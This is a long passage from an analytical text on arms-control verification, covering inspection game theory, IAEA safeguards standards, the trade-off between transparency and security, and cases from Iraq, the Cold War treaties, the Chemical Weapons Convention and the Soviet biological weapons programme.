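The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 why the parties cannot ignore doubtful alarms. They studied a cartel whose members agree to restrict output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has secretly sold more than agreed, or only that demand was weak. The members deter cheating by starting a price war of fixed length whenever the price falls below a certain level. The threat works, so nobody cheats and only weak demand sets off price wars. The members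 know this but must fight the price wars anyway, because cheating would be profitable if low prices were excused.

Suppose that both states in the enrichment game have a discount factor of 0.9, and that an alarm goes off in 5 per cent of years if both comply and in 90 per cent if one cheats. One year of racing after each alarm is enough to deter cheating, and false alarms reduce each state's average payoff only from 3 to about 2.9. If monitoring is worse, and an alarm goes off in 20 per cent of years when both comply and 50 per cent when one cheats, deterrence requires four years of racing after each alarm. The average payoff then falls to about 2.2, even though neither state ever cheats.

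The firms in Green and Porter's model could judge whether others were cheating only from the market price. States can investigate suspected cheating before they respond, and each investigation that clears an innocent party prevents an unnecessary race. Punishing some innocent parties is unavoidable only when doubt remains after the parties have learned all they can.

### The standards for nuclear safeguards

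The IAEA has had to quantify these trade-offs. It uses accounting, inspection and surveillance, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its standard agreement with NPT members aims to deter the diversion of material "by the risk of early detection". The agency defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should be able to detect that such an amount is missing, and reflects how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components.

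| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

For the most sensitive material, the agency has traditionally planned for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a missing significant quantity, with lower targets of 50 or 20 per cent elsewhere. It usually keeps the false-alarm probability in its statistical tests at or below 5 per cent. By the formula above, a 90 per cent chance of detection requires 2.3 findings a month if inspectors have one month, and 0.19 a month if they have a year. This is why separated plutonium requires much more attention than reactor fuel.

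At a large plant, the targets for detection and false alarms can conflict. Suppose a factory processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error in its yearly accounts has a standard deviation of 40 kg, or half a per cent of the total. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors must ignore apparent losses of less than about 66 kg. They would then have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 117 kg, or nearly 15 significant quantities of 8 kg each. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of just 8 kg, they would have to accept false alarms in 86 per cent of years without any theft. Inspectors therefore draw up accounts more often than once a year and back them with cameras and seals.

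The agency originally applied the same criteria to every state with the same kinds of plant. It now plans for each state as a whole, starting from the ways that state could obtain material for a weapon. It still uses significant quantities and timeliness goals as planning figures. Where the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it makes fewer routine inspections and relies more on random visits at short notice. It has also relaxed the timeliness goal for spent fuel in those states from three months to a year.

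Inspection theory gives some support to treating states differently. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that choosing a detection probability for a single state means assuming what that state would gain and lose by cheating. One probability cannot fit several states with different incentives. A 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state that would lose nine times as much from discovery as it could gain from success. For a state that would lose a tenth as much as it could gain, even 90 per cent is slightly too low. The American statistician Carl Bennett said that IAEA administrators who wanted a common figure were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Separate figures would require the agency to judge its members' motives, which a uniform standard at least avoids.

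### Three inspections or seven

In talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how many on-site inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so the gap in numbers may not have been what prevented a deal. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed that year, did not cover underground tests.

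Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not findings from seismology. The Soviet side also had to consider that inspectors might spy (see the next section). Science could narrow the disagreement but not settle it. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining possibility of a hidden test as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and concealing the work, and the consequences for a state caught cheating.

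The number of inspections needed to deter cheating depended heavily on such judgements. Suppose that seismographs record 50 ambiguous tremors a year, all equally suspicious, and that inspectors choose among them at random. Three visits give a 6 per cent chance of catching a single secret test, and seven give 14 per cent. By the formula 1/(1 + *b*), three visits deter that test only if the violator would lose about 16 times what it hoped to gain if discovered. With seven, a loss of about 6 times the gain is enough. But if a useful programme would take ten tests in the same year, three visits have a 50 per cent chance of catching at least one, and seven have an 81 per cent chance. An official who feared a single hidden test could therefore consider seven visits inadequate, while one who thought that only a series of tests would matter could consider three reasonable.

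A state could also wait until the inspectors had used all their visits, a problem that Dresher's model addresses. With two tremors, one permitted visit and a *b* of 10, the state can safely test at the second tremor and gain 1 if the inspector spends the visit on the first. To make testing at the first no more attractive than waiting, the inspector must visit it with probability 1/12. von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits to a plan of this kind, the state complies as long as any visits remain and cheats once they run out. With 50 tremors, his formulas imply that a quota of three runs out early in 49 per cent of years, and a quota of seven in 8 per cent. If *b* is only 1, the figures are 88 and 73 per cent. Four more visits a year would therefore have made much more difference if the world was ready to punish a secret test severely than if it was not.

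Better seismographs could have substituted for more inspections. If they had reduced the number of ambiguous tremors from 50 to 20, Khrushchev's three inspections would have covered 15 per cent of them, slightly more than the 14 per cent that Washington's seven would have covered of the original 50.

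## When inspection reveals too much

The Soviet Union resisted on-site visits in the test-ban talks partly because it expected the inspectors to spy. Monitoring good enough to prove that a state complies may also weaken it by revealing its secrets, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman consider this trade-off the main reason arms agreements are rare. They argue that fear of secret cheating prevents a deal only when the inspections needed to reassure one side would endanger the other.

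### A model of the trade-off

In the model, state B can try to build a new weapon and state A wants to stop it. Each year the two divide benefits worth 1 in total, such as territory or influence. An attempt lowers B's payoff by *k* and succeeds within the year with probability λ. If it fails, A detects it with probability τ when B is closed to inspectors, and with a higher probability τ′ when B is open. A can respond with sanctions, air strikes, war or new weapons of its own. The model treats all of these as one conflict that lowers payoffs.

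A can pay B not to arm by offering it a larger share of the benefits. Let N be what B would get over time if it had the weapon, V what it gets if A catches it and the deal collapses, and G the total that the two states save by keeping the deal. A deal without inspections is possible when

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλ(N − V) − *k*.**

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, which is the largest reward A can offer multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is what B expects to gain from a year of cheating.

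Suppose δ is 0.9, so that all future benefits are worth 10. Without a deal, the two states would race, leaving A with 6 and B with 3, so G is 1. With the weapon, B would get 8. If *k* and λ are both 0.2, the deal holds as long as A would detect at least 72 per cent of failed attempts. If A's satellites and spies would detect only 50 per cent, B has to admit inspectors for the deal to hold.

A deal with inspections has to meet the same condition with τ′ in place of τ, and with G and V adjusted because A may now strike while B is exposed. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. There is also a security requirement. Let W be what A would get from a conflict that it started while B was open. The deal must give A at least W, or A will use what it has learned. It must also give B at least what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The two amounts together cannot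 exceed the total available:

**W + λN + (1 − λ)V − *k*/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ).**

Here V, B's payoff from a race it enters with its secrets intact, is 3. W can then be at most 6.22, barely more than the 6 A would get from racing a closed B. The table shows how quickly this can rule out a deal, assuming that A's own intelligence detects 50 per cent of attempts and that B loses whatever A gains in a conflict.

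| A's gain in a conflict from each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 72% |

In the last row, no amount of inspection works. Enough inspection to deter B would also make it worthwhile for A to attack.

Coe and Vaynman show that when inspectors learn only whether B is arming, some deal is always possible, no matter how tempting the weapon is. If A sees cheating at once, the worst that can happen is the race A would have faced anyway. This seems to remove the problem of breakout, but only because A gives up no weapons under the deal. If A had to dismantle its own arsenal, it would enter the race in a weaker position than if it had never signed.

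The trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets is worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places, and when those places contain other secrets. Inspectors can visit a few large plants to check a ban on producing bomb material, but to check a ban on turning that material into warheads, they might have to search many military bases for work that resembles ordinary explosives testing. A government that already lets journalists report on its economy and armed forces has less to lose from either kind of inspection than one that keeps this information secret.

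### Iraq's obstruction of inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had to declare everything it had, and the Council tied the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament, as the Arms Control Association explains. A United Nations commission, UNSCOM, checked the declarations alongside the IAEA. Iraq repeatedly delayed or blocked the inspectors, who left in 1998. Ritter (2000), in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, notes that the Council took another year to create a successor to UNSCOM. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to end weapons programmes that Iraq had suspended by 1996 but planned to resume once sanctions ended.

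Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also guarded him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior officials in Washington took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it still had something to hide.

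One rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. *Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on his FBI interrogations, finds this plausible, while Coe and Vaynman say that no evidence supports it. The locations of the blocked inspections favour their view, because Saddam could have bluffed by obstructing inspectors anywhere, but almost all the blocked visits were to palaces and sites connected with his security. This evidence is imperfect, since inspectors looking for hidden weapons would also have started with the security office that used to hide them.

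Plain concealment explains the early years better than the trade-off does. Iraq kept most of its biological programme secret until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), a favourite tactic was to delay inspectors for an hour or two while Iraqi staff cleared a site. Saddam expected nothing worse than continued sanctions and limited strikes. The trade-off fits Iraq's conduct better in the late 1990s, when the country had little left to hide.

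Coe and Vaynman also claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. They point out that American investigators established the truth at modest cost after the invasion, so sufficient inspection was possible. But those investigators had an occupying army behind them and no longer needed the regime's consent. And if the US government wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, it might have rejected a report that found no weapons.

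### Warships that needed no inspectors

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the number, size and guns of large warships, but neither provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open dockyard, so the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another" long before it was finished. In effect, the parties relied on their own intelligence. Cold War negotiators later used the term "national technical means" for such tools, which by then included satellites.

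Intelligence could miss small violations, such as the oversized Japanese and Italian cruisers. The Admiralty accepted this risk because it was confident it would notice large ones. The treaties could do without inspectors partly because their parties were willing to tolerate some cheating.

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly recall trained men from civilian jobs. Governments knew that inspection could address this problem, because Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War well enough to satisfy both Britain and France. But Germany had little choice about accepting inspectors after losing the war. Britain refused similar inspections because some of its stocks of war material were so low that it depended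 on other countries not finding out. American officials worried that Japan would learn about the defences of the Philippines through inspections.

Britain's reasons fit the theory only loosely. In the model, inspection helps a rival to win a conflict, but the cabinet was especially worried about losing the confidence of France, a friendly country. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to protect France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French that this promise was worth little.

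A competing explanation is that governments limited only the weapons they considered offensive. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report little sign of this in the British and American records. They cite the historian E. H. Carr, who observed that each government described the weapons it relied on most as defensive. Their own explanation is more convincing, because officials at the time gave ease of detection as a reason for limiting battleships and not aircraft.

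### What Cold War negotiators feared

In 1951 the CIA studied how the United States and the Soviet Union might check limits on each other's forces. It concluded that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but also reveal more American secrets. It then tried to work out which side would learn more and recommended restricting what inspectors could see. This is good evidence for the theory because the analysts weighed the trade-off before anyone knew whether a treaty would follow.

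Coe and Vaynman compare two later negotiations. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants either. By 1972, when the two countries signed the first strategic arms agreement, the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite. The negotiators dropped inspections, and they limited launchers, which were visible from space, instead of the missiles inside them. But better satellites were not the only reason the later talks succeeded. The 1964 freeze would also have locked in a large American lead, which had mostly disappeared by 1972.

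The INF Treaty of 1987 was harder to verify because its missiles were on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. As a treaty came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit plants that made stealth aircraft and radar. They nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

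Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant made the SS-25, which the treaty permitted, and had also made the SS-20, which it banned. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages. American engineers designed an X-ray device that measured the second stage through the missile's container, so inspectors could tell which missile was leaving without opening the container.

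The Soviet leadership had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. When the Politburo discussed inspections of forces in Europe in 1986, the chief of the general staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions. The politicians overruled him because they thought inspections would embarrass the army without weakening the country.

This reassessment fits the theory but makes it harder to test. Leaders who want a treaty for other reasons may persuade themselves that inspections are harmless. A researcher would have to measure the danger before the outcome was known, to avoid explaining every success by a mild trade-off and every failure by a severe one. Public positions are a poor guide to that danger, since the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would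 refuse.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the rivalries in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in very large arms races, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the severity of the trade-off between monitoring and secrecy depends on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell its military use from its civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much that monitoring exposes. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory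 may learn how the country builds many other drones, both military and commercial.

They judged distinguishability by asking whether the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines and operate in visibly different ways, and how quickly an owner could convert one into the other. They judged integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. They applied these criteria to 24 technologies that are weapons or carry weapons, and left out components such as microprocessors. Some technologies changed category over time, so the 24 technologies produced 29 cases.

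| Combination | Cases | Examples | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology, 1957–1970 | Agreements face few technical obstacles |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Agreements rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets, 1944–1970 | Agreements are possible but may need intrusive inspections |
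| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Cyber weapons; motor vehicles; drones since 2006; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a dead zone. The only agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, a claim that a later section examines.

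Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually identify a Soviet satellite's purpose. By the late 1970s armed forces and companies used satellites for many purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States insisted was civilian. American officials thought only close inspection could settle such questions, but feared what it would reveal about their own satellites. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

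Poor relations between the superpowers do not fully explain this failure. The two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making little progress, and they signed the INF Treaty during the last round. Because these comparisons involve the same rivals, they are better evidence for the effect of technology than the totals in the table.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain the 1972 missile agreement differently from Coe and Vaynman. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known launch centres. These changes, as well as better satellites, had made an agreement easier to check.

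The dead zone contains only five cases, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers classified each one. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised military units, and the related civilian industries as reaching into much of the economy. Yet they classify chemical technology as having few uses and modern biotechnology as having many. If chemical technology were moved to the dead zone, the zone would include the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has extensive inspections and nearly universal membership. The scheme is therefore better at identifying where inspection will be difficult than at proving that an agreement is impossible.

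### Political change as a route to agreement

The properties of a technology usually change slowly, but governments can reach an agreement after years of refusing one. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, attributes such shifts to uncertainty caused by political upheaval. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests can make a rival government less sure of its earlier judgement of the country. Vaynman argues that this doubt makes an agreement more likely, even if nobody knows whether the new leadership will be easier to deal with.

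The enrichment game shows how this can happen. Suppose that A gets 3 from restraint if B complies, and 1 from a race. If B cheats, A gets 1 when it finds out in time and 0 when it doesn't. Light monitoring detects half of all cheating and lowers A's payoff by 0.1, including the loss from the secrets A has to reveal in return. Intensive monitoring detects 90 per cent and lowers the payoff by 0.25. The table gives A's expected payoff from each choice, with the best in bold.

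| Chance that B will comply | Race | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **1** | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 40% | 1 | 1.20 | 1.40 | **1.49** |
| 70% | 1 | 2.10 | **2.15** | 2.12 |
| 90% | 1 | **2.70** | 2.65 | 2.54 |

If A was almost sure that B would cheat but now sees a 40 per cent chance that B will comply, A has reason to try an intrusively monitored agreement. Vaynman calls this risking. If A used to trust B but now has some doubts, A has reason to replace an informal understanding with a lightly monitored treaty. She calls this hedging.

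Vaynman's main example of risking is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to limit their weapons. Soviet officials had their own doubts about Reagan, whose party had lost ground in the 1986 elections and who was in trouble over secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible. But Gorbachev's rise both made Soviet intentions uncertain and brought in leaders who were more willing to accept inspectors, and one case is not enough to separate the two effects.

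### Ways to reveal less

Negotiators can try to limit what inspectors learn beyond whether the state is complying. Under managed access, the host lets inspectors in but controls what they see. At a sensitive site, the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention allow the host to cover equipment, switch off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. But a cheating host would cover the evidence as well. The host must therefore offer another way to answer the inspectors' questions, and the inspectors must judge whether it is good enough. When American officials discussed the convention in 1984, the defence secretary's office wanted unimpeded access to all military sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the Soviet Union would get the same access to American sites.

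An information barrier measures something secret but reveals only whether it passes an agreed test. For example, a sealed detector could examine a warhead and show a green light if it contained plutonium. Both sides have to trust the device, because the inspectors may fear that the host has rigged it to always show green, and the host may fear that it secretly records details of the warhead. The X-ray device at the Soviet missile plant was a less strict version of this idea, because inspectors saw an image of part of the missile. Soviet officials later complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed.

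Neutral inspectors can see everything and report only whether the state complies. In principle this removes the trade-off between verification and security, but both sides have to believe that the inspectors are impartial and can keep secrets. The CIA's infiltration of UNSCOM gives other governments reason to doubt that their secrets would be safe.

Sampling reduces the number of sites inspectors see. As with visits to suspicious tremors, it works much better against large programmes than small ones. It also protects secrets less well than it might seem to, because inspectors see more of the sites each year. If they visited a new random sample of 20 out of 100 sites each year, they would see about two-thirds of them within five years.

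Negotiators can also limit where inspections take place or how long they continue. The 1953 Korean armistice confined inspectors to certain ports of entry, and the INF Treaty ended its inspections after 13 years. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran concentrated monitoring on reactors and centrifuge plants instead of military bases, where inspectors might have collected information useful for an attack. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that Iran might have refused a more thorough agreement and that imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating.

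A broader ban can be easier to check. Between the world wars, governments could in theory have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors would not have to tell army trucks from civilian ones, but the economic cost would have been enormous. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe instead suggest limiting what states do with a technology, not whether they have it. Other states can often see an attack on a satellite without inspecting anyone's factories. But they can respond only after the attack, which is too late if the first use is decisive.

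## What nuclear, chemical and biological agreements show about detecting violations

Agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give outsiders very different powers to look for violations. The IAEA counts nuclear material at declared sites. The OPCW inspects declared chemical plants, and any member state can ask it to search an undeclared one. The BWC has no inspectors. States have cheated under all three arrangements, and how each violation was discovered helps show what inspectors can and can't find.

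### Iraq's accounts were correct

The IAEA checks nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. A plant's operator records how much material it had at the start of the year, how much arrived and how much left. Inspectors then measure what is there. If a plant started with 500 kg, received 100 kg and shipped 80 kg, it should have 520 kg. If the inspectors measure 517 kg, the 3 kg difference is either missing material or measurement error.

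Counting declared nuclear material can reveal that some is missing, but not that a state has other material it never declared. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and declared the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre, near Baghdad. Inspectors usually came twice a year. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they counted the fuel and found it all in place.

Iraq was meanwhile enriching undeclared uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at a larger plant at Tarmiya. It used calutrons, machines in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms, which a bomb needs, curve more tightly than the rest, so collectors can catch them separately. The United States had used calutrons to make material for the Hiroshima bomb, and later published much of the technology because better methods had made it obsolete. Western intelligence agencies did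 not expect anyone to use it again.

The discovery followed Iraq's defeat in 1991. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and an Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the calutrons. On 28 June an IAEA team reached a military site near Fallujah while trucks were carrying calutron parts away. Iraqi guards fired over the inspectors' heads, but the team photographed the trucks, and Iraq admitted the programme about a week later. Inspectors rarely have such good information or such wide powers in a country that has not been defeated.

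After invading Kuwait, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from its declared fuel, hoping to finish before inspectors noticed. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

A state that wants a bomb will choose the route that others are least likely to notice. Suppose that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a diversion from a declared plant but only a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret one. In the enrichment game, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter a violation, so the state will leave its declared material alone and build the secret plant, unless that costs too much. Raising the chance of finding a secret plant to 35 per cent would change its decision, while raising the chance of catching a diversion to 99 per cent would not.

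### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that it gives the agency wider access to information and sites, so that the agency can offer assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that accepts it must report its uranium mines, its research on making and reprocessing nuclear fuel, the factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the calutron buildings at Tuwaitha or lie about buildings that inspectors could ask to enter.

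Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of such a visit, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Enrichment leaves tiny particles, so inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the dust to find out how far the uranium was enriched. Away from nuclear sites, the protocol generally requires them to have a question or inconsistency to resolve, and the host may restrict what they see.

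South Korea provides some evidence that the protocol works. In 2004, a few months after its protocol took effect, the government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium four years earlier. It did so while preparing the fuller declarations that the protocol required. However, the amount was far too small for a weapon, and a government hiding a weapons programme would have had much more reason to lie.

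The value of a clean report depends on how likely inspectors were to find a violation if there was one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is hiding an enrichment plant. If inspectors see only its declared sites, a clean report leaves that probability at 10 per cent. If the protocol gives them an even chance of finding a hidden plant, a clean report lowers the probability to about 5 per cent.

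At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those without a protocol in force. Staying out does not prove bad intentions. Brazil, for example, wants to protect its centrifuge designs and objects to new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. But the protocol is voluntary, and the states with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse it.

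Some states with very little nuclear material have a further exemption, called a small quantities protocol, that suspends most routine inspections. The IAEA decided in 2005 that the original version was a weakness in the system, and no longer draws conclusions about states that use it. Fifteen states still used it at the end of 2024.

### What chemical inspectors check

Chemical inspectors cannot track the quantity of every toxic substance, because industry makes and consumes many of them in very large amounts. The CWC instead sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses. States must declare the plants that make these chemicals (Bertha 2021, *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

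| Class | Example | Yearly production that a state must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use | More than 100 g |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | More than 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | More than 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

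OPCW inspectors visit some of these plants to check that the declarations are accurate. The American Chemical Society reports that by June 2014 inspectors had carried out more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds in over 80 countries, and had visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. Plants in the last row of the table deserve particular attention because many are small and switch often between products, which would make them relatively easy to convert to weapons work.

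States also had to declare and destroy their existing weapons. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, reports that states declared 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous weapons and 1,811 tonnes of less lethal ones. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. OPCW staff carried out 2,053 inspections during the destruction, which ended when the United States finished destroying its weapons in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's extended deadline.

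Inspectors watched the destruction of declared chemical weapons, which is firm evidence that those weapons are gone. It is weaker evidence that inspection made states disarm, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, to destroy most of their chemical weapons.

Inspectors have had less success with weapons that states did not declare. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declarations were still open in March 2026, and that the former government's chemical weapons programme may have used more than 100 sites.

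Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but Novichoks were on none of its lists. Bertha explains that states did not report them in their routine declarations, so inspectors had nothing to check. The parties added them to the convention's Schedule 1 list, effective June 2020.

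The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov publicly revealed work on the Novichok agents in 1992, before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, so ignorance does not fully explain their omission. Governments knew enough to ask questions but had not given inspectors the task of looking for the agents.

### The inspection that no state has requested

The CWC's drafters expected some states to hide weapons at undeclared sites, so they let any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

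Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through a hypothetical case. The inspected state learns at least 12 hours before the inspectors land which site it must open. It has up to 36 hours after they land to bring them to the site's perimeter, and up to 108 hours after they land to let them inside. A violator could therefore have about five days to clear evidence out of the buildings. Inspectors at the gates can search departing trucks but not people or private cars. Once inside, they have 84 hours, which is enough time to analyse perhaps five to seven samples.

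Even a government that is fairly sure of a violation may decide not to request an inspection. Suppose it puts the chance of a violation at 80 per cent, and the chance that inspectors would find convincing proof if there was one at 30 per cent. The inspection has only a 24 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused state can claim that inspectors cleared it. Requesting an inspection makes sense only if the gain from proof is more than about three times the loss from failure.

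The workshop identified other drawbacks to requesting a challenge inspection. The accuser may have to reveal intelligence, which is likely to leak because Council members pass what they learn to their governments. The accused state can demand a challenge inspection in return. Many governments would be offended if the accuser did not raise its suspicions privately first, but a private warning gives a violator more time to hide evidence. In 2002, the United States was publicly accusing Iran of breaking the convention but had not asked for an inspection.

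In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) offer a different explanation: states do not use challenge inspections against a violator whose patron is a great power. This may be part of the reason, but a patron would need 30 other votes to stop an inspection, so its power must come mainly from what it could do to the accuser outside the Council. The drawbacks Tucker describes would discourage an accuser even when the target had no patron.

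Each year that passes without a challenge inspection makes it harder to request one. Tucker's experts thought that one or two inspections a year would be healthy, because governments would come to see them as normal. Bertha adds that after such a long wait, the first inspection would attract huge attention, and an unclear result could discredit the whole procedure. Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 despite that risk, instead of bombing Syrian sites.

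The right to request an inspection may deter violations even if nobody uses it, since a potential violator cannot be sure it will stay unused. But the OPCW cannot exercise this right itself. When allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan reached the OPCW, its head told the Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such situations. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, IAEA inspectors can request access themselves, without a government first making a public accusation.

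### The Soviet biological programme

A state that suspects a violation of the BWC can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto any investigation there. The Soviet government greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty in 1972. From 1974 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other medical products. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilisation.

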